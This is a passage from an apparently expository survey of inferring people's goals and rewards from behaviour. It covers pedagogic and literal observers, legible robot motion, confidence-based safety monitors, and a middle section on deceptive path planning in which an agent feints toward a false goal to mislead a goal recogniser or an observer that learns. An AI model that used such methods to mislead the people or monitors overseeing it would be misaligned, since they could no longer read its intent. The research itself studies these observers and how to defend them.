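This protection is of limited use, because a robot that only needs to repeat what it saw can copy the actions without inferring a reward. Hong and colleagues say the reason to infer a reward is to use it in situations that nobody can foresee. They also acknowledge, as the other group does, that some environments would amplify even a small error in the reward, so they prove nothing about how well a robot would perform with the reward it infers.

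### Which of the assumptions fit people

The mildest condition in these theorems is that the agent's most frequent action is its best one. This is plausible for simple, familiar choices, such as which of two drinks someone usually orders. It does not hold for Alice, who reliably ends up at the donut store although she set out for the café, or for the shopper who never notices the cheaper peanuts. Strongly biased agents can also violate it, which helps explain why inference with a fixed Boltzmann model sometimes did worse than using no evidence in Chan and colleagues' simulations.

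A single β for every situation is much less plausible. People make more mistakes when a choice is unfamiliar or they are tired, and an observer will tend to read those mistakes as weak preferences. The observer may still know what a person likes best, but it should be wary of trading one of the person's concerns against another.

The assumptions about discounting and dynamics are the least realistic. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount future rewards vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to have the right rate. People also hold false beliefs about how the world works. Hong and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people underestimated the effects of inertia on moving objects and overestimated their own control over chance events.

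How much such errors matter depends on the task. If the observer needs to infer one quantity, such as where someone is trying to land, and the person's biases only slightly change what they do, the limit on the average error can be informative, and the observer can calculate the curvature it depends on. The divergence is harder to measure, because the observer must compare the assumed behaviour with that of a person whose true reward is known. A good fit to the observed actions cannot replace this comparison, since the observer at the fork fitted the short-sighted agent perfectly with θ = 0. The observer also cannot learn the planner from the same actions alone, because different combinations of planner and reward can produce the same behaviour.

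The negative results matter more for an observer inferring someone's preferences in general, who has to consider many possible rewards and apply the answer in new situations. The results might also differ for people, because the theorem about the discount rate assumes that agents discount by a constant factor. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

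## Agents that plan with the observer in mind: teachers and deceivers

The agents in these theorems act only for their own reward, and anything an observer learns from them is a by-product. The proactive car at the junction likewise looked aggressive by accident. An agent that knows someone is watching can instead choose its actions based on what the observer will infer from them. A cook showing a beginner how to prepare chicken may wash their hands more slowly and visibly than they would alone.

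An agent that wants to inform or mislead an observer plans using a model of that observer. An observer who expects the agent simply to pursue its own reward therefore has the wrong model of how it plans.

### From doing to showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, start from a literal agent, which follows the Boltzmann rule and ignores its audience. A literal observer assumes such an agent and applies Bayes' rule:

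P_observer(intent | path) ∝ P_literal(path | intent) × P(intent)

A pedagogic agent, or teacher, chooses its path by what this observer would conclude from it:

P_teacher(path | intent) ∝ P_observer(intent | path)^α

At α = 0 the teacher chooses a path at random, and as α grows it more strongly favours the path that makes the observer most confident of the true intent. A pedagogic observer in turn uses P_teacher as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

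Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches a person cross a park and tries to learn whether people may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. Suppose a literal person uses either surface half the time if the grass is allowed, and strays onto it 10% of the time if it is not. With equal priors and α = 4, the formulas give:

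| Where the person walks | Literal person, grass allowed | Literal person, grass forbidden | Literal robot's belief that grass is allowed | Teacher, grass allowed | Teacher, grass forbidden | Pedagogic robot's belief that grass is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 50% | 10% | 83% | 97% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| Pavement | 50% | 90% | 36% | 3% | 99.6% | 3% |

A teacher who is allowed to walk on the grass nearly always does, because walking on the pavement would leave the robot unsure whether the grass is allowed. The pedagogic robot assumes the teacher behaves this way, so when the teacher walks on the pavement, it concludes that the grass is almost certainly forbidden.

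### Which wrong assumption costs more

Either robot can meet either kind of person, which gives four pairings. The table shows the robot's average log loss in the park. Lower is better, and a robot that ignored the person would score 0.69.

| | Literal person | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Pedagogic robot | 1.15 | 0.09 |

The literal robot learns more from the teacher than from the literal person it expects, even though its model of the teacher is wrong. The pedagogic robot does worse after watching a literal person than if it had not watched at all. Half of the literal people who are allowed to walk on the grass use the pavement anyway, and the robot becomes almost certain that they had to use it.

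Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff U:

U(teacher, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

Each inequality has a one-line proof. The pedagogic robot is the best reply to the teacher, so no other robot does better with the teacher. The teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would, and this is the only assumption needed about the teacher. The literal robot is the best reply to the literal person, so no other robot does better with that person.

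The theorem ranks how well each pair does, not how much worse each mistake makes the result. Part of the literal robot's advantage comes from watching a more helpful person. A robot that has to pick one assumption should consider how much it would lose by picking the wrong one. In the park, that loss is 0.33 − 0.09 = 0.24 for a literal robot with a teacher, and 1.15 − 0.59 = 0.56 for a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The robot should therefore assume teaching only if the chance that the person is teaching exceeds about 70%. The threshold could be lower in other games, because a teacher's signals might help a robot that understood them so much that missing them would be the worse mistake.

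### Tests with human teachers

Ho and colleagues had 60 people move across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them and then play on a different grid.

The teachers crossed more of the safe colours than people playing for themselves did, and sometimes walked in loops over them. They returned to a previously visited tile an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Both groups still won about the same number of points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which modelled everyone as acting without an observer in mind, recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the other group's.

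Milli and Dragan then gave the same paths to a literal and a pedagogic robot and counted how often each robot rated the true reward function most probable. In their model, the teacher also tries to earn points for itself, and gets a bonus whenever the literal robot's belief in the true reward rises. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people playing for themselves than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot with teachers. When simulated teachers followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, so the real teachers must have departed from the model, even though its settings had best matched people's demonstrations in earlier work.

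Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people who are supposed to teach do so only some of the time. The literal model fitted 89.7% of the people playing for themselves better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. When 30% of the simulated teachers behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot still scored 97% when every simulated teacher mixed the two ways of acting equally, but only 90% when each had the mixture that best fitted one real person, so differences between individuals mattered too.

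This explains only part of the result, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge, because a pedagogic robot at 90% would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must also have differed from the model in some way that nobody has identified.

Giving the pedagogic robot the mixture model did not make the robot more accurate, even though that model predicts the teachers' moves far better. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen in a small example with two intents and nine recorded actions. One model exactly matches the frequency of every action under each intent, but assigns the nine true intents a joint probability of only 1/8. A model that predicts the actions less well assigns them a higher probability, 4/27. (The paper prints a figure equal to 8/81, which would reverse the result, but its own data give 4/27.) The example relies on a prior that treats the two intents as equally common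 when one occurs twice as often, an error that the less predictive model offsets. The same thing can happen with a correct prior, because a model can also predict behaviour better by capturing details unrelated to intent.

### Plans made to be readable

Robots can also act as teachers through legible planning, in which a robot chooses a plan that lets an observer recognise its goal early. The method in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* generates up to 200 plans for the true goal, works out what a goal recogniser would infer after each step of each plan, and picks the plan that reveals the goal best on average, with an optional penalty for length. Without the penalty, the chosen plans scored 54% higher for legibility than optimal plans across nine planning domains, but they were about twice as long. With a penalty strong enough to keep the plans at optimal length,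 the gain shrank to 1%.

The robot has to compute legibility from the observer's point of view. The paper's example is a rescue robot that can detect obstacles inside a building, while its commander outside has a map without them. The robot compares its routes on the commander's map and takes one that stays away from other possible destinations, even though it crosses obstacles. If the robot were wrong about the commander's map, it might take a harder route that was no clearer to the commander. The benchmark does not measure this risk, because the planner always has the correct observer type, even in tests where the observer misses parts of the plan.

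A teacher without a model of the learner can use itself as the model. The artificial teachers in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) learn to infer their own goals from their own demonstrations, and adjust the demonstrations to make the goals easier to tell apart. This helps to the extent that the learner draws the same conclusions from a demonstration as the teacher would.

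A robot can also misjudge what people want to know. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came towards them. One program made the robot's destination as readable as possible, three others signalled on which side it would pass, and a fifth ignored legibility. The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the two were on course to pass at a comfortable distance of at least 0.8 metres:

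| What the robot's motion signalled | Time before closest approach |
|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 s |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s |
| A passing side chosen in advance | 1.22 s |
| A passing side adapted to the person (two versions) | 1.16 s and 1.63 s |

The first two rows do not differ significantly, so making the destination readable did not help. People in a hallway already know that the robot is heading for the other end, and the straight line that shows this most clearly may run directly at them. Another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it, and the two versions that adapted the side to the person also did better in this test than the program without legibility.

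These times do not prove that people understood the robot sooner. A robot that moves over to signal which side it will take also makes room, which lengthens the measured time even if the person infers nothing. Participants gave similar answers for all five programs when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go.

An observer can show what it has inferred by the way it moves. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot control a movement together, and the robot moves in a way that reveals which goal it has inferred. People could see when the inference was right and hand over control earlier. Their effort fell by 27%, although the tasks took 12% longer.

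### How the standard observer is misled

A robot can use the same model of its observer to reveal its goal or to hide it. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) score a route's legibility by the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the journey with more weight on the early part. They score illegibility the same way, using one minus that probability. Their planner handles several observers at once, some friendly and some hostile. Staying in a hostile observer's view sometimes conceals the goal better than staying out of it.

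In deceptive path planning, as Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, define it, an agent looks for a path that gives an observer the least chance of identifying its destination before it arrives. The observer is usually a cost-based goal recogniser that expects near-optimal routes. In simplified form, its posterior is

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × exp( [cost(start to G) − cost(here to G)] / α )

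The bracket measures how much closer the agent has come to goal G, and α (unrelated to the teacher's α) is how much inefficiency the observer expects. Wasted steps cancel, so only the agent's starting point and current position matter.

Suppose an agent on a grid is heading for either A, which is 3 squares to the left and 7 up, or B, which is 3 to the right and 7 up. Both are 10 steps away, the priors are equal, and α is 1. The agent wants A. If it walks straight up for 7 steps, it is 3 steps from each goal, and the observer still gives each a probability of 50%. The agent then turns left and reaches A after 10 steps in total, the fewest possible. The observer has made no mistake, but it gets no evidence favoring A until the eighth step.

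The agent can also walk to a square next to B. It is then 1 step from B and 5 from A, and the observer gives B a probability of 98%. Turning back to A makes the journey 14 steps long instead of 10. The observer rates this route as improbable for A because an efficient agent heading for A would hardly ever take it. A deceptive agent heading for A takes it so that the observer will expect it to go to B.

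The observer could do better with a different planner model. If it knows that a share f of the agents that come this close to one goal turn away to the other, the probability of A is f. The approach carries no information if half of them turn away, and is strong evidence for A if 90% do. An observer that knows an agent always feints can therefore infer its goal as easily as an honest agent's.

The observer also makes a smaller error if it expects more inefficiency. With α = 4, it gives B a probability of 73% instead of 98% when the agent is next to B. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) point out in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that if the observer expects unlimited inefficiency, nobody can mislead it, because it considers all goals equally likely whatever the agent does. In that case, their simulated deceivers took the shortest route. However, expecting more inefficiency also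 makes the observer less sure about honest agents. With α = 4, it would be only 73% sure that an honest agent one step from B was going there.

Remembering the path would also help the observer. Masters and Sardina define the last deceptive point as the final point at which the true goal is not yet more probable than every other goal. On both routes to A, this is the square midway between the goals, where the observer has 3 steps left to react. On the route past B, however, the agent gives itself away earlier, by taking a step back from B when an efficient agent heading there would have gone in. The standard observer still gives B a probability of 88% after that step. Masters and Sardina's later rationality measure would lower the observer's confidence at this point, but B would remain the most probable goal. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) warns that agents that appear irrational may be rational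 and deceptive. A sudden turn should therefore lead an observer to consider a different kind of planner as well as lower its confidence.

### An observer that can intervene

In most work on deceptive paths the observer only watches. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, let it place one obstacle at one of several points. It chooses the obstacle i that makes this sum largest:

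Σ P(G) × (cost of reaching G with obstacle i in place), summed over the goals G

Suppose the observer can block only one goal. An obstacle near A would add 10 steps to a journey there, and one near B would add 6 steps to a journey to B. An observer that is 98% sure of B blocks B, so an agent actually going to A avoids the 10-step delay. Blocking A delays the agent more on average whenever the probability of A exceeds 6/16, or 37.5%. An observer that expects half of all apparent approaches to B to be feints should therefore block A, even without knowing which goal the agent wants.

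The reverse also holds, because some uncertainty does not harm the observer. One of the two grids that Suttle and colleagues tested has several goals whose cost no available obstacle can change. Agents that planned to confuse a passive observer wasted steps making these goals look likely, which did not affect the observer's choice of obstacle.

The researchers compared agents that planned for a passive observer with ones that anticipated the observer's choice of obstacle, and with cautious ones that prepared for the worst obstacle. Deception mattered most during what they call the critical deception window, which ran from steps 1 to 5 on one grid and steps 19 to 30 on the other. During this window, the observer's belief changes sharply with the agent's position, and the obstacle greatly affects the agent's journey. Agents that anticipated the observer's choice usually had shorter journeys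 than those that planned for a passive observer, and did as well as or better than the cautious ones. Outside the window, the results were mixed.

The observer in these tests is easy to exploit because it keeps the standard model throughout and the experimenters decide when it acts. Letting it wait for better evidence would not solve the problem by itself, since an obstacle makes less difference when it comes late.

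### An observer that learns from each encounter

An observer that meets the same agent repeatedly can learn its habits. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated runs of 400 consecutive encounters on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, each with five candidate goals. They repeated every run 100 times. The observer is a neural network that takes the agent's positions and gives a probability for each goal. It first trains on shortest routes, so it starts with the usual assumption that the agent will move efficiently. In each encounter, it sees the first 40–60% of the route and predicts the goal. Afterwards it sees the whole route and the true goal, and updates its weights once.

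Agents with a fixed way of deceiving did well at first because the observer had trained only on honest routes. Their advantage steadily disappeared, and by the last encounter the observer recognised their true goals early in the journey. An agent that adjusted its behaviour after each encounter also lost ground, because it was always responding to the observer's previous state. The most successful agent was trained to allow for the observer's learning and kept varying its routes. Throughout the 400 encounters, the observer gave this agent's true goal a lower probability than the true goal of any other agent.

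In a second test, Cao and colleagues used a pursuer that headed for whichever goal the observer considered most probable and tried to catch the agent on the way. They ran the test with the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 encounters. As the observer gained experience, the share of agents caught rose for every kind of agent, though most slowly for the one that kept varying its routes.

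The set-up helps both sides in ways that real encounters may not. The observer always finds out the true goal, which someone watching a courier or a burglar might never do. After each encounter, the agent receives the observer's full list of probabilities, which is its only feedback on whether the deception is working. The study did not test an observer that kept its predictions private, which would make the agent's task harder. The observer also adjusts only to the latest route, so the study did not test one that goes back over old routes.

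It is also not entirely clear what the observer learned. The paper says in one place that the true goal changes at random between encounters, but elsewhere suggests that each run keeps one starting point and goal. If the goal stayed the same, the observer could have improved partly by learning where the agent usually goes, rather than by getting better at reading deceptive routes.

### The same observer against a teacher and a deceiver

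In the park example, a deceiver would walk on the grass when that is forbidden and keep to the pavement when the grass is allowed. Against this deceiver, the literal robot's log loss would be 1.41. Its loss would be 0.33 with the teacher, 0.59 with a literal person and 0.69 if it ignored the person. The pedagogic robot's log loss against the deceiver would be 4.41, because it gives every signal more weight.

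A literal observer risks more by misreading a deceiver than by misreading a teacher, partly because the two agents have different aims. A teacher, as Milli and Dragan define it, leaves a literal observer at least as well off as literal behaviour would, whereas a successful deceiver leaves it worse off. If the observer misreads a teacher, it therefore misses only the extra information the teacher conveys, but misreading a deceiver can make it confidently wrong.

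The experiments support the claim about teachers better than the claim about deceivers. Real people's teaching helped literal programs, though only in one small game with eight possible rewards. The deceivers and the observers they misled were all programs on simulated grids, so the results provide little evidence of how easily such routes would fool a person. No study here gives one observer both a teacher and a deceiver and compares it with an observer that knows which it is facing. Yammanuru and colleagues plan readable and unreadable routes with the same observer model, but they also use that model to score the routes.

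Both losses depend on how the agent teaches or deceives. A teacher that misjudges its audience may not help at all, like the robot that advertised its destination in the hallway. A deceiver that only keeps its route ambiguous delays a literal observer without making it believe anything false. If a deceiver repeats the same feint, an observer that learns can work out where it is really going. An observer unsure whether an agent wants to be understood has reason to prefer the literal model, because in the park the pedagogic model did worse than the literal one with everyone except the teacher.

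## A robot that notices its model of a pedestrian is failing

An observer that is unsure how an agent plans can still check, action by action, how well its assumed planner predicts what the agent does. This is most urgent for a robot that moves among people, because a false inference can end in a collision within seconds. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, found a way to do it with a number that the robot's model already contains. Researchers usually take a low β to mean that the person is erratic. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model, since a person's steps can look like poor choices simply because the model lacks whatever explains them. (Masters and Sardina's rationality measure lowers a goal recogniser's confidence for a similar reason.)

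The running example is a small quadcopter that crosses a room where a person is walking. The robot knows where the person is going, but not that there is a coffee spill on the way. When the person steps around the spill, a robot with a fixed, high β keeps expecting them to walk straight to the goal, and flies dangerously close to them.

### Updating the confidence

The robot assumes that the person wants to reach a goal g by the shortest path. If the person is at x and takes a step u, the value of the step is

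Q(x, u) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖

which is minus the length of the step and the distance that remains after it. The robot keeps a short list of candidate values for β and updates its belief b after every step:

new b(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) × b(β)

Here P(u | x, β) is the Boltzmann probability of the step. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about β, just as the observer at the fork used it to update its belief about the intent.

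Suppose the person starts 6 metres from the goal and takes 1-metre steps in any of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. The robot considers only β = 10 and β = 0.05, and initially treats them as equally likely. The person takes one step straight ahead and then two diagonal steps to the left, around a spill. The last column gives the robot's predicted chance that the next step will be directly left, at right angles to the original path.

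| Step | Its probability if β = 10 | Its probability if β = 0.05 | Belief in β = 10 afterwards | Chance that the next step goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% | 6.2% |
| Straight ahead | 94% | 13% | 88% | 1.5% |
| Diagonally left | 2.8% | 12.9% | 61% | 4.8% |
| Diagonally left again | 0.7% | 12.8% | 8% | 11.3% |

The first diagonal step adds only about 35 centimetres to the person's route, but someone with β = 10 would rarely accept even that. After the second, the robot gives its model little weight and spreads its prediction over all eight directions.

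Fisac and colleagues' robot rejects any point on its route where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. If the person had taken a second straight step instead of swerving, the robot's estimate of the chance of a step to the left would have fallen to about 0.2%, and it could have used the space on that side. Once the person swerves, the robot has to avoid that space. A robot with β fixed at 10 would never estimate the chance at more than 0.002%, so it would fly through the space even after the swerve. A robot with β fixed at 0.05 would always estimate the chance at about 12%, even for someone walking in a straight line.

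With this update alone, a long straight walk would make the robot slow to notice a problem. Each straight step multiplies the odds on β = 10 by about seven, so if the pedestrian took ten straight steps and then two diagonal ones, the odds would still be above a million to one. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the belief slightly back towards equal probabilities between updates. If the belief moves a tenth of the way each time, the probability of β = 10 is never above 95% when a swerve begins, and the same two diagonal steps bring it down to about 16%.

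The robot can infer the person's goal at the same time by keeping a joint belief over goals and values of β. It then loses confidence only when the person's steps fit none of the goals it knows.

### Tests on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in three settings, 48 walks in all, and replayed the recordings to a simulated quadcopter. One version of the robot updated its belief over a small set of β values. The other two kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

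When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three versions did about equally well. When people stepped around the spill, the updating robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner. The other two came closer to the person. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then to one the robot did not know about. The three versions kept similar distances, but the updating robot was several seconds faster.

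The robot with β = 0.05 also came closer to people than the updating one, even though it was supposed to be the cautious version. This may be because a model with β near zero predicts that people walk randomly. Nine steps of 1 metre in random directions typically take a person about 3 metres from where they started, but someone who walks steadily in a direction the model doesn't expect will be 9 metres away. A robot with low confidence in this model can therefore still be unprepared for what the person does.

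The method assumes that people don't react to the robot, and the recorded people could not. Only one part of the safety guarantee is strict, a limit on how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path, which holds whatever the person does. The other part is the probability that the person will be within that margin, and its accuracy depends on the robot's model of the person. To compute this probability quickly, the robot uses the risk at the single most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole route, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. If the risk were 1% at each of ten independent moments, the total would be almost 10%. Real moments are not independent, and the robot replans constantly, so the true figure should be lower, but a route that meets a 1% threshold can still have a total risk above 1%.

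Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee, based on how wrong the robot's predictions were on recorded movements. The robot draws a region around each new prediction large enough to have covered a chosen share of those errors. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies this to people working beside a robot. In simulations with recorded human movements, its regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those of a method based on an industrial safety standard, which assumes a constant speed. The estimated rate of dangerous failures was about one per million hours. The guarantee covers new people only if they move like the people in the recordings.

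### How quickly a robot can notice

A warning that the model is failing is useful only if it comes in time. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculate how long a robot's belief about a person takes to change. They treat the belief as a system controlled by the person's actions, and search for the sequence of actions that brings it to a given point soonest or latest.

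In one case, a person walks through a bookstore while the robot's model expects them to head for the door. The robot chooses between β = 1 and β = 0 and gets a new observation every 0.45 seconds. It counts as having noticed the misfit when its belief in β = 0 reaches 90%. If it starts with equal probabilities, the shortest possible time to reach that threshold ranges from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations. At the assumed speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person covers 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time.

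Detection time depends on where the person starts. In the open space near the door, the person can walk directly away from it, which the model cannot explain. In a cramped corner, the few steps that avoid the shelves fit a walk to the door about as well as a walk to somewhere else. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should be more careful around people in confined spaces. Detection also takes longer if the robot starts by trusting its model. To become 90% sure that the model is wrong, a robot that began at 50% needs evidence that favours this conclusion by 9 to 1, while one that began 90% sure that the model was right needs 81 to 1.

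These times are minimums that apply when a person reveals the misfit as clearly as possible. There is no general upper limit, because a person with another aim may walk towards the door for as long as their route allows.

Bajcsy and colleagues calculate the longest time that inference could take in a different problem, where an automated car must infer whether an oncoming driver will go straight or turn left. They assume that the driver delays the inference as much as possible, but takes only actions with a probability of at least 27% under the driver's real goal. The automated car can plan for both manoeuvres until this time has passed, then commit to one. In simulations where it began by treating both goals as equally likely, the smallest gap between the cars averaged 0.55 metres with this approach. When it committed after a third of a second, a time the researchers chose by rule of thumb,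 the average was −0.76 metres, meaning the cars overlapped. Planning for both manoeuvres throughout was also safe, but left the car 6.9 metres from its destination at the end of the run, compared with 3.4 metres when it committed after the calculated time. The calculation depends on the assumed planner being roughly right, so it cannot show how long a robot might take to discover that the planner is wrong.

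Detecting danger two seconds earlier can prevent a crash. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) adds β to a neural network that predicts how nearby cars will move. When the network's predictions fail, a lower β widens them, up to about 33 times the original variance. In one simulated scene, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane in front of an automated car travelling at 21 metres per second. With β, the automated car detects the danger 52 metres before the stop line and brakes smoothly, whereas without β it detects the danger at 10 metres, brakes as hard as it can and still crashes. The result was similar when another driver ran a stop sign. Nakamura and Bansal picked both scenes because the network was likely to fail in them, and they set the lowest allowed β by hand so that the car would avoid a crash in both. The tests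 therefore don't show how often the same settings would make a car brake unnecessarily.

### Drivers who react to the robot

The pedestrian model does not suit traffic, where drivers respond to each other. Tian, Sun and colleagues extend the method to a robot car merging into a roundabout or changing lanes on a highway (*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, 2021). The car assumes that the human driver either leads, expecting the car to adapt, or follows and adapts to the car. It infers the driver's role together with β.

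The car uses this inference in a safety monitor, a program that takes over the controls when a collision is nearly unavoidable. A traditional monitor guards against anything the other car could physically do, so it often intervenes unnecessarily. Tian and colleagues' monitor ignores actions to which the driver model assigns very low probability. As β falls, fewer actions have such low probability, until the monitor again guards against almost everything. Low confidence therefore leads to worst-case planning as well as to the prediction of a random walk.

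They ran 20 simulated encounters for each kind of driver. The table gives the results at the roundabout. A higher override rate means the monitor was in control more of the time.

| Monitor | Human driver | Collisions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | As modelled | 0% | 23.3 |
| Worst case | Distracted | 0% | 42.1 |
| Roles and β | As modelled | 0% | 4.7 |
| Roles and β | Distracted | 0% | 41.7 |
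| Roles only | Distracted | 25% | 11.3 |
| β only | As modelled | 0% | 24.7 |

The distracted driver keeps the controls constant and ignores the robot car. Without β, the robot car keeps relying on its model of this driver and collides in a quarter of the encounters. With β, it never collides, but it does no better than the worst-case monitor, because this driver's behaviour contains nothing the model could use.

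The bottom row shows that noticing a mismatch is a poor substitute for a better model. The monitor in that row uses a model in which drivers ignore the robot. Cooperative drivers kept making room for the robot, which the model did not predict, so confidence in the model stayed low and the monitor intervened about as often as the worst-case monitor.

Predicting cautiously takes more computation as the number of people grows. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes the original method much faster by running thousands of sampled futures in parallel on a graphics processor. The program updates its estimates of the goal and β together, and can produce about 125 predictions per second for one person. The team tested it on a wheeled robot in a room of about 10 by 5 metres, with up to five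 people walking between changing goals.

At first the robot was too cautious around several people, because its predictions covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues fixed this by adding an assumption to the model that a person standing still will not suddenly move fast. They also reset the belief to uniform whenever someone left a goal. The robot could then move among the people at an average of 0.7 metres per second with one of its two planners, but it had some near misses. The researchers attribute these to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people, who often adjusted their paths to the robot.

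### When the robot's list lacks what the person wants

The same idea applies to a robot that learns what to do from a person's guidance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The arm's model includes three features that a person might care about: efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. The arm infers how much weight the person gives each feature, along with β. Since rescaling the weights can offset any change in β, the researchers fix the weights' overall size.

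Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right answer. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the robot's list, the robot's belief spread over all the possible weights, with low values of β. An observer with a fixed, high β would have picked whichever weights fitted best.

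People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. The robot then has to decide at once whether to learn from the push. For this, Bobu and colleagues derive a quick estimate:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (‖push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²))

The smallest push is the one that would have changed the known features by the same amount with the least effort. The number k is the dimension of the push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind effort. Suppose the only feature in the robot's model is the distance to the table, and only the downward part of a push changes it. If a person pushes 3 units down and 1 unit sideways, the difference in the formula is 10 − 9 = 1. If they push 3 units down and 4 sideways, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16, so the estimate is a sixteenth as high. The larger sideways push suggests that the person is trying to change something missing from the robot's model.

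The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its known features explain the push, and learns less from the push when that probability is low. The conversion relies on earlier pushes by 12 other people, whose aims the researchers had assigned.

In the final study, 12 people corrected an arm that either held the cup too high or carried it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the correction concerned a feature the robot knew about, and estimating β made no significant difference compared with learning fully from every push. On the other tasks, the robot that estimated β ended significantly closer to the behaviour the researchers had specified, and its estimate of what the person wanted changed less along the way. Participants also reported that it learned fewer things they had not meant to teach, but they did not rate it as better at understanding them or completing the task.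 A robot that ignores a push it cannot explain avoids learning something false but still doesn't do what the person wants.

### Why a low β does not identify the error

In one case from the arm experiments, a low β wrongly suggested that the robot's list of objectives was missing something. People who were asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually. The robot's model measured the distance at every point along the path, so its best path would have lowered the cup to the table at once and kept it there. The right feature was on the list, but people planned their movements differently from what the robot assumed. No single weighting stood out after one such demonstration, although the robot found the right one after all twelve. Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot tell a gap in the list from an error in the Boltzmann model. A low β could also mean that the person is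 careless.

A robot may not need to know which of these is true, because it can slow down, keep its distance or ask the person what they want. But to correct its model, it has to know whether to add an objective, change the planner or allow for something it failed to see.

The opposite failure, in which a wrong model fits the person's actions, is more dangerous because the robot stays confident. When Bobu and colleagues had people start from a different position, some who moved the cup away from their bodies also moved it away from the laptop. The robot then became confident that they were protecting the laptop. A longer list of possible objectives makes such accidental fits more likely. More varied demonstrations help, because when people took a different path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, the robot's confidence was low.

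Fisac and colleagues' formula also has a blind spot of this kind. It counts only distance, so standing still carries no penalty and has the same value as a step straight towards the goal. Someone who stops for a long phone call will therefore look highly rational, and the robot will become more confident that they are about to walk on. The short-sighted agent at the fork likewise triggered no warning once the observer's list included θ = 0.

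### When the agent saw something that the observer did not

The pedestrian who steps around the coffee has a good reason, but the robot can't see the floor. Benac and colleagues study the same problem in medical records. Suppose low blood pressure calls for treatment A and high blood pressure for treatment B, and a quarter of patients have low blood pressure. Every doctor chooses correctly, but the record omits blood pressure. A standard observer would conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake 25% of the time. A β-based method would lower its confidence in the model without indicating that information is missing.

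Their method assumes that the doctors are close to optimal and asks how much information must be missing if that is true. It first infers the reward that best explains the recorded data, and then freezes it. For each patient n, it then looks for the smallest adjustment z_n to the reward that would make the doctors' actions look nearly optimal:

minimise Σ ‖z_n‖, while keeping the mismatch between actions and optimal policy below a set limit

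Freezing the reward matters because the method could otherwise improve the fit by changing what it assumes all the doctors want. The adjustment can differ between parts of the record, so unlike a single β for the whole record, it also shows where the recorded facts are not enough to explain a decision.

In simulated navigation tasks, the adjustment was larger when more information was hidden. It was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one choice, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two choices, and 2.7 when two hidden facts each determined one choice. In records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, the average adjustment was 13.7 when the observer saw only the time. It was 13.6 when the observer also saw measurements that did little to predict treatment, and 5.6 when the observer saw all the recorded measurements.

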